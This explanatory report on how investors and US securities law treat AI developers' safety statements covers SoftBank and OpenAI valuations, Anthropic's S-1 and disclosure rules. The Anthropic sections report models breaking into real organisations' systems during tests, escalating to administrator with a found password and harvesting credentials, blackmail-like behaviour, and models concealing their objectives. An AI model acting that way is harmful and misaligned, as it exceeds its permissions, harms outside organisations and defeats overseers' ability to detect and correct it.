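Jesse Sobelson, an analyst at BTIG, called SoftBank "the only real way to directly play OpenAI in today's public markets" (The Straits Times' *SoftBank rides AI boom with $2.05 billion quarterly profit on OpenAI bet*). SoftBank's shares closed at ¥5,839 on Monday 14 September, down 10.72 per cent from ¥6,540 (Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*). Chan (2026) linked the fall to calls over the weekend to slow AI development (*Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*).

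Dividing SoftBank's percentage fall by the OpenAI stake's share of SoftBank's equity value gives an estimate of OpenAI's percentage fall. If that share were 40 per cent and OpenAI's loss of value caused all of SoftBank's fall of about 11 per cent, OpenAI's implied fall would be about 11 / 0.40 = 27.5 per cent.

Reported figures give nearly the same answer. The stake's recorded value of $99.6 billion was about ¥15.3 trillion at the exchange rate in Mint's article. SoftBank had 5,699 million shares in June, according to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026), so at ¥6,540 each the company was worth ¥37.3 trillion, and the stake was 41 per cent of that. SoftBank's shares lost ¥4.0 trillion in value on the day, which is 26 per cent of the stake's recorded value. A 26 per cent fall would reduce OpenAI's valuation from $852 billion to about $630 billion.

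However, SoftBank also owns about 90 per cent of Arm, a listed chip designer. Before deducting loans secured on it, this stake was worth ¥53.1 trillion in June, more than three times as much as the OpenAI stake. Tokyo closes hours before New York opens, so traders selling SoftBank on Monday had to guess how far Arm would fall. If they expected it to lose 4 per cent, roughly what other American-listed chip shares went on to lose, that alone would have taken ¥2.1 trillion off SoftBank's value. The remaining ¥1.9 trillion of SoftBank's loss is 12 per cent of the OpenAI stake. Arm had probably become less valuable since June, which would make that percentage somewhat higher.

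The calculation also assumes that investors accept SoftBank's valuations, which they do not. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) gives SoftBank's net asset value, its holdings minus its net debt, as ¥58.3 trillion in August. The stock market valued the company at 64 per cent of that in September. If investors discount every asset equally, a loss of ¥4.0 trillion in market value corresponds to a loss of ¥6.2 trillion in assets, or 41 per cent of the OpenAI stake. If instead they already valued the OpenAI stake at half its recorded value and accepted the recorded values of the other assets, the loss implies a 52 per cent fall in the value they gave the stake.

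| Assumption | OpenAI's implied fall |
|---|---|
| Stake is 40% of equity value; SoftBank falls 11% | 27.5% |
| Reported stake, share count and share price | 26% |
| The same, but traders expect Arm to lose 4% | 12% |
| Investors discount all of SoftBank's assets equally | 41% |
| Investors value the OpenAI stake at half its mark | 52% |

Debt also complicates the estimate because it magnifies changes in SoftBank's net asset value. SoftBank's net debt was 13 per cent of its holdings in June, so a 10 per cent fall in the holdings would have lowered its net asset value by 11.5 per cent. The estimate here allows for this by using the stake's share of net asset value. Using its share of total holdings would exaggerate OpenAI's fall. Neither method allows for what lenders might do. SoftBank has a $10 billion loan linked to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares, and Observer reports that a significant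 fall in that value can force SoftBank to post cash or repay early. A fall in OpenAI's value could therefore cost SoftBank more than the loss on its stake.

New borrowing alone can also lower SoftBank's share price. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, reported on 15 September that SoftBank had secured a larger loan than the $10 billion it was seeking. Traders who heard about the loan on Monday may have sold because of SoftBank's debts, whatever they thought of OpenAI. Those who did sell because of OpenAI may have been reacting to its delayed listing.

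The method became even less reliable in the autumn. SoftBank's shares fell 11 per cent on 6 November, rose 13.9 per cent on 10 November and fell 14.5 per cent on 20 November. By 24 November they had dropped to ¥3,166, giving the company a market value of ¥18.0 trillion. The book value of its OpenAI stake, with October's final instalment added at cost, was about ¥17.1 trillion, or 95 per cent of SoftBank's market value. At that valuation, Arm and everything else SoftBank owned would have been worth hardly more than its debts. Investors more likely doubted the OpenAI valuation or feared that SoftBank would run short of money. Nico Rosti, an independent researcher, wrote that they were pricing the risk of bad news about "an asset that cannot be sold at a screen price" (IANS's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026)).

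The fall in SoftBank's share price on 14 September is reasonable evidence that investors thought OpenAI was worth less on Monday than on Friday. It can't show whether they thought the loss was closer to a tenth of OpenAI's value or to half.

### OpenAI's postponed listing and smaller funding round

OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026 and expected to complete it that year. In September, Altman explained the postponement by saying that, given everything happening with safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to ..." (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

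That month OpenAI was also hoping to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December it wanted no more than $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion, and had given investors more time to decide. World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年* relays these figures from the Financial Times, which spoke to six people who knew about the talks.

Both valuations are asking prices. The cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion is 11 per cent, but the lower figure is still 47 per cent above March's valuation of $852 billion. If the round closes on these terms, OpenAI will be able to announce a big rise in its valuation, and any damage from the summer's safety incidents will not appear in the official record.

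The postponement and the lower price need separate explanations. The timing of the postponement partly supports Altman. He spoke before AI shares fell sharply in the autumn and two months before Anthropic listed, so neither event had happened when he made the decision. Waiting was also costly for a company that spends billions of dollars more than it earns each month. But a company with large losses might want to avoid a public offering anyway, and would rather talk about safety than about its accounts. A delay also means that outsiders wait longer to read its prospectus. Garfinkle wonders whether it is easier to discuss apocalyptic fears about the future than concerns about the present. Altman's explanation is believable as one reason among several, but outsiders can't tell how much it mattered.

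Safety is a weaker explanation for the lower price than the companies' finances. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, while Anthropic's was $567 million. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, about the same as Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September. Investors told the Financial Times that the two companies shouldn't have similar valuations, and these figures support that view.

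The fall in AI shares and Anthropic's listing fit the timing of OpenAI's lower target better than its losses alone do, because OpenAI was already losing money when it asked for $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had first hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and listed at $1.5 trillion, a quarter less. The same proportional cut would have taken OpenAI's target from $1.4 trillion to $1.05 trillion. OpenAI cut its target by much less than that, so no unexplained part of the cut is left to attribute to its own safety record.

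Safety concerns may still have affected valuations across the industry. If investors paid less for Anthropic because they feared regulation or a slowdown, those fears would also lower OpenAI's valuation, because investors compare the two companies. But the backers' complaints listed in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* are about OpenAI's losses, its ambiguous annualised figures and its attempt to present the lower valuation as a benefit, not about safety. One investor with money in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. Investors can also now sell Anthropic shares on any trading day, which they can't do with OpenAI shares.

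### Who reacts when no share trades

Employees are often the shareholders with the most to lose, because their ordinary shares lack the protections that new investors get. An employee who takes a warning seriously can sell in the next tender offer, ask for more of their pay in cash, or leave. An unusually large number of sellers in a tender offer would be useful evidence of the warning's effect, though employees also sell for unrelated reasons, such as buying a house.

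Lenders react to warnings differently from shareholders. In the earlier worked example, a warning of danger raised a developer's valuation because investors expected faster growth. A lender gets the same interest however fast the company grows, so for the lender the main effect is that the yearly risk of failure rises from 2 to 3 per cent. OpenAI already finds borrowing expensive because no major agency has given it a credit rating. Investors can also watch the cost of insuring the debt of SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, against default. This cost reached a four-year high in early November, according to Infobae's *SoftBank, inversora en OpenAI, perdió USD 7.000 millones en tres meses* (2026), but it also reflects SoftBank's other problems.

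Cloud companies decide how many data centres to build for a developer. Anthropic's fixed commitments for computing include $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, so a call for slower progress gives those two companies little immediate reason to change their plans. OpenAI's spending commitments are not binding, and critics quoted by TechCentral.ie doubt their reliability. A supplier that expects OpenAI to slow down might therefore build less or ask for money in advance, and either would hurt OpenAI even if no investor sold shares.

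Customers can respond faster than any of these groups, but there is little sign that they left OpenAI. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter, which began in the month of the hack, though revenue might have grown faster without the hack.

Safety claims can also affect charities. Some of Anthropic's employees pledged shares to charity before the company listed. A charity expecting such a gift has to guess what the shares will be worth, and it may plan to spend less after an alarming statement, even if nobody has yet set a new price.

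### What private investors know

An investor negotiating to put billions of dollars into a private developer can ask for unpublished test results and incident reports, promise to keep them secret, and decline to invest if the developer refuses to share them. OpenAI gave prospective investors a forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027, which became public only because someone told the press.

Investors' access to private information can hide the effect of a safety statement. Suppose investors learn of a serious incident in May and reduce their offers, the company closes a round in June, and it discloses the incident publicly in July. The June price already reflects the bad news. An outsider who compares it with the price of the next round will find no effect, and may conclude that investors don't care about safety.

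Better information does not guarantee a more accurate price. The developer chooses what to show investors, and those who think the price is too high usually can't bet against a private company. Suppose ten investors with $5 billion each are considering a $20 billion round, and a safety warning leads six to withdraw. The other four can still supply the whole sum at the original price. To measure the warning's effect, an outsider would need to know what all ten were willing to pay before and after they heard it.

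## What a developer must disclose when it sells shares to the public, and afterwards

Someone who buys ten shares in a public offering can't ask to see unpublished test results, as a large private investor can. US law therefore requires the company to publish a registration statement and lets buyers sue if it contains a material error. For AI safety, this protection depends largely on which facts count as "material".

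### When a safety fact is material

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important and it significantly alters the "total mix" of information that investors already have. The US Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company had told shareholders before a takeover vote. Amodei's opinion that AI could destroy humanity would hardly alter the mix, because he has published it repeatedly. A test in which a model copied itself to an outside server might alter it if the developer had not published the result.

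Many safety facts concern events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company denied holding merger talks while it was holding them, though the talks might not have led to a merger. The Court said the importance of such an event depends on its probability and its magnitude, considered against the company's business as a whole.

For the hypothetical company worth $125 billion, a 1 per cent chance, in one year only, of an accident that wipes it out costs shareholders an expected $1.25 billion. If the same risk returns every year, it takes 11 per cent off the valuation, which few investors would consider unimportant. A test result that raised the yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points would take 1.2 per cent off the valuation. SEC staff accept 5 per cent as a first rough threshold for errors in a company's accounts, but warn against relying on the percentage alone. The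 test result could still be material despite its small effect on the valuation if it showed, for example, that a safeguard the company advertises does not work.

Courts don't do this calculation, and nobody knows the probability of an AI accident well enough to do it reliably. *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) makes it risky for a company to argue that a worrying behaviour appeared in too few test runs to mean anything. The maker of a cold remedy had not disclosed reports that some users lost their sense of smell, and argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance, because investors act on weaker evidence.

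Materiality depends on what matters to investors, so harm to other people is material only to the extent that it affects the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

### Silence and half-truths

A company does not have to disclose a fact merely because it is material. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the company stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that a new international shipping rule was about to make much less useful, but it did not discuss the rule in its reports. When it announced that customers were giving up storage space, its shares fell by about 41 per cent. The Supreme Court held that a pure omission cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the anti-fraud rule that deals with misleading statements, even if another regulation required the disclosure. Investors can sue over a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because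 of what it leaves out. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who does not mention eating a whole cake and one who admits only to having had dessert.

A listed developer that says nothing about a failed safety test has made a pure omission, at least until it has to file a report that calls for the information. If it announces that every model goes through a safety review before release but leaves out that the reviewers objected to the latest one, it has told a half-truth.

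Partial publication is harder to classify. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November, in the middle of the offering, it reported that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions alone don't make the estimate misleading, and the estimate is METR's rather than Anthropic's. But Anthropic would have a problem if it repeated the figure to investors while knowing that the redacted evidence supported a different conclusion.

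The rules for a registration statement, such as a Form S-1, are stricter. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the company left out material facts it was required to include, so a company can owe damages for omitting a fact from its S-1 even if it would owe none for omitting it from a blog post.

### Where safety belongs in an S-1

SEC rules put safety matters into three parts of the document. One is the risk factors section, where Item 105 requires the company to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. The company must group these factors under headings and put generic risks at the end. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also add a summary of no more than two pages. Anthropic's section is about six times the 15-page threshold.

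Item 303 requires management to discuss the company's finances, including known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect income or cash. Safety plans can belong in this discussion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about twice the company's revenue in the previous 12 months. A developer with such commitments has to consider whether holding back a model could leave it short of cash, and disclose that risk if it is reasonably likely.

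Item 103 requires companies to describe material lawsuits. Anthropic is challenging the Department of War's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The lawsuit arose from a safety policy, as the department applied the label after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeal panel upheld the label in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns that the dispute could harm its reputation however it ends.

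### What Anthropic and SpaceX tell investors

Anthropic describes some dangers only as possibilities and others as having already happened, and the difference matters legally. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) and NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* quote several of the passages in the table.

| Subject | What Anthropic says could happen | What it says has happened | Reported by |
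|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and efforts to prevent this might fail | – | Los Angeles Times |
| Unauthorised actions | Agents could delete data, break into systems or make payments before anyone can intervene | Four models entered real outside systems during tests | NDTV, Mills |
| Manipulation | Even harmless incidents could bring lawsuits and regulation | Some models behaved in ways resembling blackmail | NDTV |
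| AI-led research | Misaligned models could undermine the work or operate outside Anthropic's controls | Models write much of its code and increasingly do its research | Nolan |
| Misuse | People could get round safeguards, or someone could switch them off by accident | Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets and got into a few | NDTV Profit |
| Pacing | Safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost revenue | It recently delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month | Tech Trenches |
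| Insurance | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe | – | Nolan |

On 30 November, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as a safety measure. Tech Trenches points out that investors could have read about a delay of more than a month five weeks earlier, in the entry on pacing in the S-1's risk factors. A share-price study that dates the news to 30 November would therefore measure the response to information that was partly old. There is little doubt that a delay had taken place, since Anthropic could be sued for inventing one in the S-1.

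Anthropic also tells investors that its safety promises are a source of risk. It warns that employees who joined because of those promises may suffer "a decline in morale, disillusionment, a loss of trust in leadership" if they think the company is not living up to them. Resignations by safety staff could make this worse.

SpaceX's risk factors take up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing, according to Boston 25 News, or about 15 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for Anthropic. Those pages also cover SpaceX's rocket business. SpaceX warns that two features it chose to offer in xAI's Grok models, the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode, carry heightened risks, including misinformation and sexual images made without the subject's consent, and may attract regulators' attention. These risks are easier for an investor to assess than Anthropic's, because SpaceX could remove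 the modes, whereas Anthropic says that it does not fully understand why its models behave as they do.

### Calling a risk hypothetical after it has happened

A warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors if it already has. Google discovered in March 2018 that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent, Alphabet, then stated in two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which described such failures only as possibilities, had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed investors' claims over these reports to proceed, even though Alphabet had fixed the fault before filing them. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

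In early 2017 Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, although it had known for more than a year that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023, with one judge dissenting on this point, that the warning could still mislead because a reader might conclude that nobody had misused the data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. The ruling therefore stands in the circuit where Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta have their headquarters.

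The court's answer better fits how people read such warnings. Someone told that a dog could bite would be annoyed to learn that it had bitten a visitor last week, even if the visitor had not yet complained. Facebook had the stronger argument on grammar, since "could harm our business" describes a future harm.

Anthropic's warning about agents that break into other systems needs the same check. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). If the S-1 had said in October only that models "could" enter outside systems, it would have had the same defect as Facebook's report.

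According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) places the incidents in the list of risks, where a reader who saw the warning would look for them. The increase from three models to four is consistent with a further incident that Anthropic disclosed in September. The Alphabet and Facebook cases were decided on whether the company had admitted that the event occurred, and Anthropic did admit that these incidents occurred.

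Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This reassurance is more open to challenge, because how reliable it is depends on who investigated and what records they had. In the same filing, Anthropic says that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so an investor has reason to ask whether the investigation could have detected concealment.

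The S-1 also warns about hackers, who, in CBS News's paraphrase, could gain access to Anthropic's proprietary data, including information about its models. Tech Trenches says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day in April when Anthropic announced it. Using a model without permission is different from stealing the data behind it, but anyone checking whether the S-1 presents risks as hypothetical should see whether it discloses that episode alongside the warning.

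SpaceX's warning about images raises the same issue. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people that Grok had produced on X. SpaceX would mislead investors if it described such images only as a potential harm without also telling them about the episode.

### What a company may say before the offering

When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its S-1, the company declined to comment and cited the quiet-period rules. These rules are meant to make investors decide based on the prospectus instead of publicity.

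A company may not offer its shares to the general public, in speech or in writing, until it files its registration statement. After filing, it may make spoken offers, and it may make written offers in a prospectus or in documents that meet SEC conditions. It can complete sales only after the SEC declares the statement effective. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview that raises interest in the company can count as an offer even if nobody mentions shares.

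Anthropic's confidential draft did not count as a filing for this purpose, so the ban on offers lasted until 26 October. For its notice of 1 June, which is a few sentences long, Anthropic (2026) relied on Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it gives only a few permitted details. Another exception, Rule 163B, lets a company ask large institutional investors privately whether they might be interested in an offering.

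Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, while offers were still forbidden. The essay's call to slow down would be an unusual way to advertise shares in a company valued for its growth. But Observer's account of the essay also quotes Amodei's view that Anthropic has shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", which is where a regulator would start if it wanted to call the essay an offer.

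Anthropic has a good defence because the essay appeared 44 days before the filing. Rule 163A protects what a company says more than 30 days before it files, provided the statement does not refer to the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop it circulating in the final 30 days. An essay that stays online may not meet the last condition, but that would matter only if the SEC first decided that the essay was an offer.

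An October post by Amodei on X is a closer call. According to Tech Trenches, he said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If he posted it before 26 October, it fell within the 30 days that Rule 163A does not cover. If he posted it later, it was a written statement made while Anthropic was marketing shares, when the SEC restricts written offers. Anthropic could reasonably reply that he was defending an old decision rather than selling anything, but he also told investors that the company had been months ahead of its rivals.

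Altman's statement to Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026 is a simpler case. He was speaking directly about an offering for which OpenAI had already submitted a draft, but saying that shares are not for sale is hard to describe as an offer to sell them.

If a company breaks these rules, buyers can sue within a year to return their shares for the price they paid, with interest, even if the publicity was entirely true. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering. Google reprinted the interview in its prospectus and warned investors that it might have to buy shares back. Anthropic's shares were worth $126 on 4 December, so no buyer would want a refund of $83, but they might if the price fell far enough in the next year.

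Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation in September that Anthropic would have to amend its draft because of the essay. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, said that such amendments are common and quick, and that the draft might already contain enough about the risks. He also said that once the SEC has signed off the disclosures, Anthropic's liability for fraud is limited. But the protection comes from having told investors about the risk. The SEC reviews a registration statement and asks questions, but it does not vouch for the answers. Anthropic says on the cover of the S-1 that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

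No SEC comment on the essay appears to be public, and Anthropic does not seem to have made a separate filing about it. The absence of a published comment means little so far, because SEC staff publish their letters to a company, and its replies, no earlier than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect. For an offering priced on 18 November, that is about 17 December.

### Section 11 in numbers

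Section 11 makes a company liable for a material error in its registration statement even if it acted honestly and carefully. Directors, underwriters and the officers who signed the statement can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe it was accurate. The safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings.

If a court found such an error in Anthropic's S-1, and the shares, offered at $83, were trading at $60 when investors sued, damages would be capped at $23 a share. That is about $22.5 billion on the 980 million shares in the basic offering, or $25.9 billion with the 147 million shares from the underwriters' option. An investor who paid $111.50 at the opening on 19 November would have lost $51.50 a share but could still claim no more than $23, because damages exclude anything paid above the offer price.

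The company can reduce the damages by proving that other causes explain part of the fall. If it shows that a general slump in AI shares would have cut the price by 15 per cent anyway, that accounts for $12.45 of the $23, and the maximum damages on the 980 million shares drop to $10.3 billion. Anthropic would need a reliable estimate of its beta to prove this, and a few weeks of prices cannot provide one. Because the company has the burden of proof, that uncertainty weakens its defence.

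At actual share prices, investors have so far had little to claim in damages. Someone who bought in the offering and sold at the low of $73.85 on 25 November lost $9.15 a share. Anyone who bought in the offering and still held the shares on 4 December had gained $43 a share, and so had no Section 11 damages even if the S-1 was misleading.

A court judges the registration statement as of the day it took effect. An accident caused by a model in December does not make a November warning false, though lawyers will ask what the company knew in November. Investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the error or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering.

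### Why early sales by insiders could matter

To sue under Section 11, investors must show that their shares were registered under the statement they are challenging. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this rule in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Slack, a maker of workplace messaging software, had listed without selling new shares, and on the first day investors could buy 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares, some of them that day, and could not show which kind he had. The Court held that Section 11 covers only registered shares.

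Tracing is difficult because brokers hold shares in a common pool at a central depository, where individual shares cannot be told apart. In a conventional offering, lock-up agreements initially keep the older, unregistered shares off the market, so every share in the pool comes from the offering. Once insiders start to sell, their unregistered shares enter the pool, and it becomes difficult for buyers to trace their shares to the offering.

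In Anthropic's case that could be 15 December, when up to 303 million more shares become available. If their owners sell them all without registering them, unregistered shares will make up about 21 per cent of a pool of 1.43 billion. An investor who then buys one share on the exchange has a 79 per cent chance of getting a registered one, which is unlikely to be enough to support a claim. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected a claim from an investor whose shares came from a pool that was 99.85 per cent registered.

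Two people who read the same false statement could therefore have different rights because one bought shares on 14 December and the other on the 16th. Investors who received shares in the offering and kept them can still trace them through the original allocation. Letting insiders sell early reduces the number of future buyers who can sue the company under Section 11, which gives the company a reason to allow early sales.

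Later sales by the seven co-founders could mix unregistered shares into the pool. Vedomosti reports that each of them has about 232 to 245 million Class A shares. Their sales in the offering did not cause this problem, because the S-1 registered those shares. Sales by the companies that bought non-voting shares in the private placement could also add unregistered shares, because non-voting shares generally turn into ordinary Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

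### Duties after the listing

A listed American company publishes an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and updates its risk factors when they change materially. Anthropic classifies itself as a "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its S-1, which gives it 90 days after the end of the year to file its annual report, so the first is due by 31 March 2027. The hypothetical-risk problem recurs with each new report, because a risk that was still hypothetical in November may have happened by March.

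Annual reports from other companies suggest that much disclosure about AI will be vague. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many companies gave few details or did not explain how they were addressing the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 per cent of the largest listed companies disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models, and mentions can rise because lawyers copy each other. Compared with these disclosures, Anthropic's account of a model using a stolen password is unusually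 specific.

A company must report certain events, such as signing a major contract or losing its chief executive, on a Form 8-K within four business days rather than wait for its next regular report. These events do not include a dangerous test result or a delay in training. They have included material cybersecurity incidents since December 2023. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, and the four days start when it decides that it is. The US Attorney General can postpone such a filing if it would endanger national security or public safety.

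This rule fits AI accidents poorly because the SEC defines a cybersecurity incident by the danger to the company's own information systems and the data in them. If hackers stole the weights of a Claude model, the numbers that determine how it works, the theft would clearly qualify. But if a Claude model broke into another company's systems, Anthropic's own systems might be safe. Anthropic would then probably not have to file this kind of 8-K for incidents like those of July, however alarming. The victim might have to file one if it was listed and the damage was material to it.

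Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") restricts companies from giving material news to selected investors before the public. If a senior executive tells a fund manager that the next model has failed a safety test, and the fact is material and not public, the company must publish it. It must do so simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional, and otherwise promptly, usually within 24 hours. The rule does not cover disclosures to evaluators who have agreed to keep the information confidential. A chief executive's blog or social media account can serve as the place of publication, but only if the company has told investors to look there. The SEC explained this in 2013, after the head of Netflix posted viewing figures on his Facebook page. Amodei announces safety plans on a personal website, which could serve this purpose only if Anthropic has told investors to look there for company news.

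Britain and the European Union, by contrast, require an issuer whose shares trade on their main markets to publish precise, price-sensitive inside information as soon as possible. It may delay only if it has a legitimate reason, can keep the matter secret and does not mislead the public. A company listed in London or Paris could therefore have to announce a serious test failure, even though no Form 8-K rule requires such an announcement in the United States. Nasdaq's rules require companies to disclose material news promptly, but investors generally cannot sue to enforce them. Since June 2026, EU rules have generally limited share prospectuses to 300 pages and barred risk factors that serve only as disclaimers. Anthropic would have had to cut its prospectus to comply. British rules introduced in January 2026 make it harder to sue over certain forward-looking statements in a prospectus by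 requiring the investor to show dishonesty or recklessness. Anthropic offered shares in Britain and several EU countries, according to Vedomosti, but it listed them on Nasdaq, so having shareholders in Europe does not by itself subject it to the European duty to announce inside information.

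## Testing a listed developer's statement for securities fraud

Section 11 covers only what a company wrote in its registration statement. Developers make most of their safety statements elsewhere, in blog posts, system cards and interviews, and an investor who loses money because of one of these usually has to sue under Rule 10b-5. The rule covers any statement connected with buying or selling a security, but the investor must prove scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was severely reckless. An investor therefore cannot win by showing only that a system card contained a careless mistake.

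### A false statement and an intent to deceive

The statement must have been false, or so incomplete that it was misleading, when the developer made it, and the error must be material. If a safeguard worked in March but failed in June, a statement published in March that it worked was true when made.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 bars investors from demanding a company's internal documents until a judge has accepted their complaint, which must name each false statement and explain what was wrong with it. Most records of safety tests are inside the company, so investors challenging a test result will probably depend on former employees, leaks, outside evaluators or the company's own incident reports.

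The complaint must also contain strong evidence of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court required facts that make an intent to deceive at least as likely as any innocent explanation. An email telling the chief executive that a model had failed its tests would help greatly to meet this standard. Unusually large share sales can also help. Dario Amodei received more than $280 million from his sale in the offering, but he sold only about 1.4 per cent of his shares, and courts tend to give little weight to sales of such a small proportion.

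The statement must also be connected to a purchase or sale of securities. Only people who bought or sold can sue, so someone who kept their shares because of a reassuring blog post has no claim. The developer need not have addressed the statement to investors. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that medical-journal advertisements for an epilepsy drug could meet this requirement, because analysts who value drug companies might rely on them. An analyst could use a system card in the same way. *Alphabet Investors Near Class Cert. In Google Probe Case* (Eslinger, 2026) describes a suit over what Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in 2020 about the fairness of Google's advertising auctions.

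### Reliance through the market price

An investor must also have relied on the statement, but few people who buy shares have read a system card. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court allowed investors to show reliance through the share price instead. In an efficient market, the price reflects all important public information, including false information, so anyone who buys at that price relies indirectly on the false statement. Courts presume reliance if the statement was public and material, the market was efficient, and the investor traded after the statement but before the truth came out.

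Without this presumption, each investor would have to prove that they had read the statement and acted on it, which would make most class actions impossible. In May 2026, the judge in the suit over Google's auctions let investors proceed as a class because questions about reliance and damages were mostly common to all of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investors Get Class Status in Suit Over Google Ads* (2026).

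The company can defeat the presumption by proving that the statement did not affect its share price, usually with an event study. *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) made this easier when the statement is generic. Goldman had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients a mortgage investment that another client had helped to design and was betting against. Goldman's shares fell by about 13 per cent that day.

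The investors argued that Goldman's assurances had kept the share price from falling earlier, even if they had never raised it. The Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the price. It also warned that a later fall in the price is weaker evidence of such an effect when the bad news is much more specific than the original statement. In 2023 an appeals court withdrew the investors' class status because this difference in specificity was too great.

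Safety assurances are often just as generic. Suppose a developer says that safety is central to everything it does, and its shares fall 10 per cent when one of its models breaks into a hospital's computers. The fall shows that investors cared about the break-in, but not that they had paid more for the shares because of the assurance. Investors would have a much better case if the developer had said that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and the shares fell on news that it had skipped the test for this model, because the news would be as specific as the statement it contradicted.

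Anthropic could also argue that the market for its shares was not efficient in its first weeks as a listed company. Courts judge efficiency partly by trading volume, and often treat weekly trading of 2 per cent of a company's shares as strong evidence of it. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that investors traded more than 846 million Anthropic shares on the first day, which is nearly 5 per cent of the company even on the fully diluted count. But in 2006 the federal appeals court in New York held that the market for newly issued shares is not efficient, partly because banks' analysts could not publish reports for 25 days after an offering. The compulsory wait is now shorter, and a court in California could disagree. Anthropic would still cite the ruling against anyone who bought on 19 November and wanted to rely on the presumption.

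### Loss and its cause

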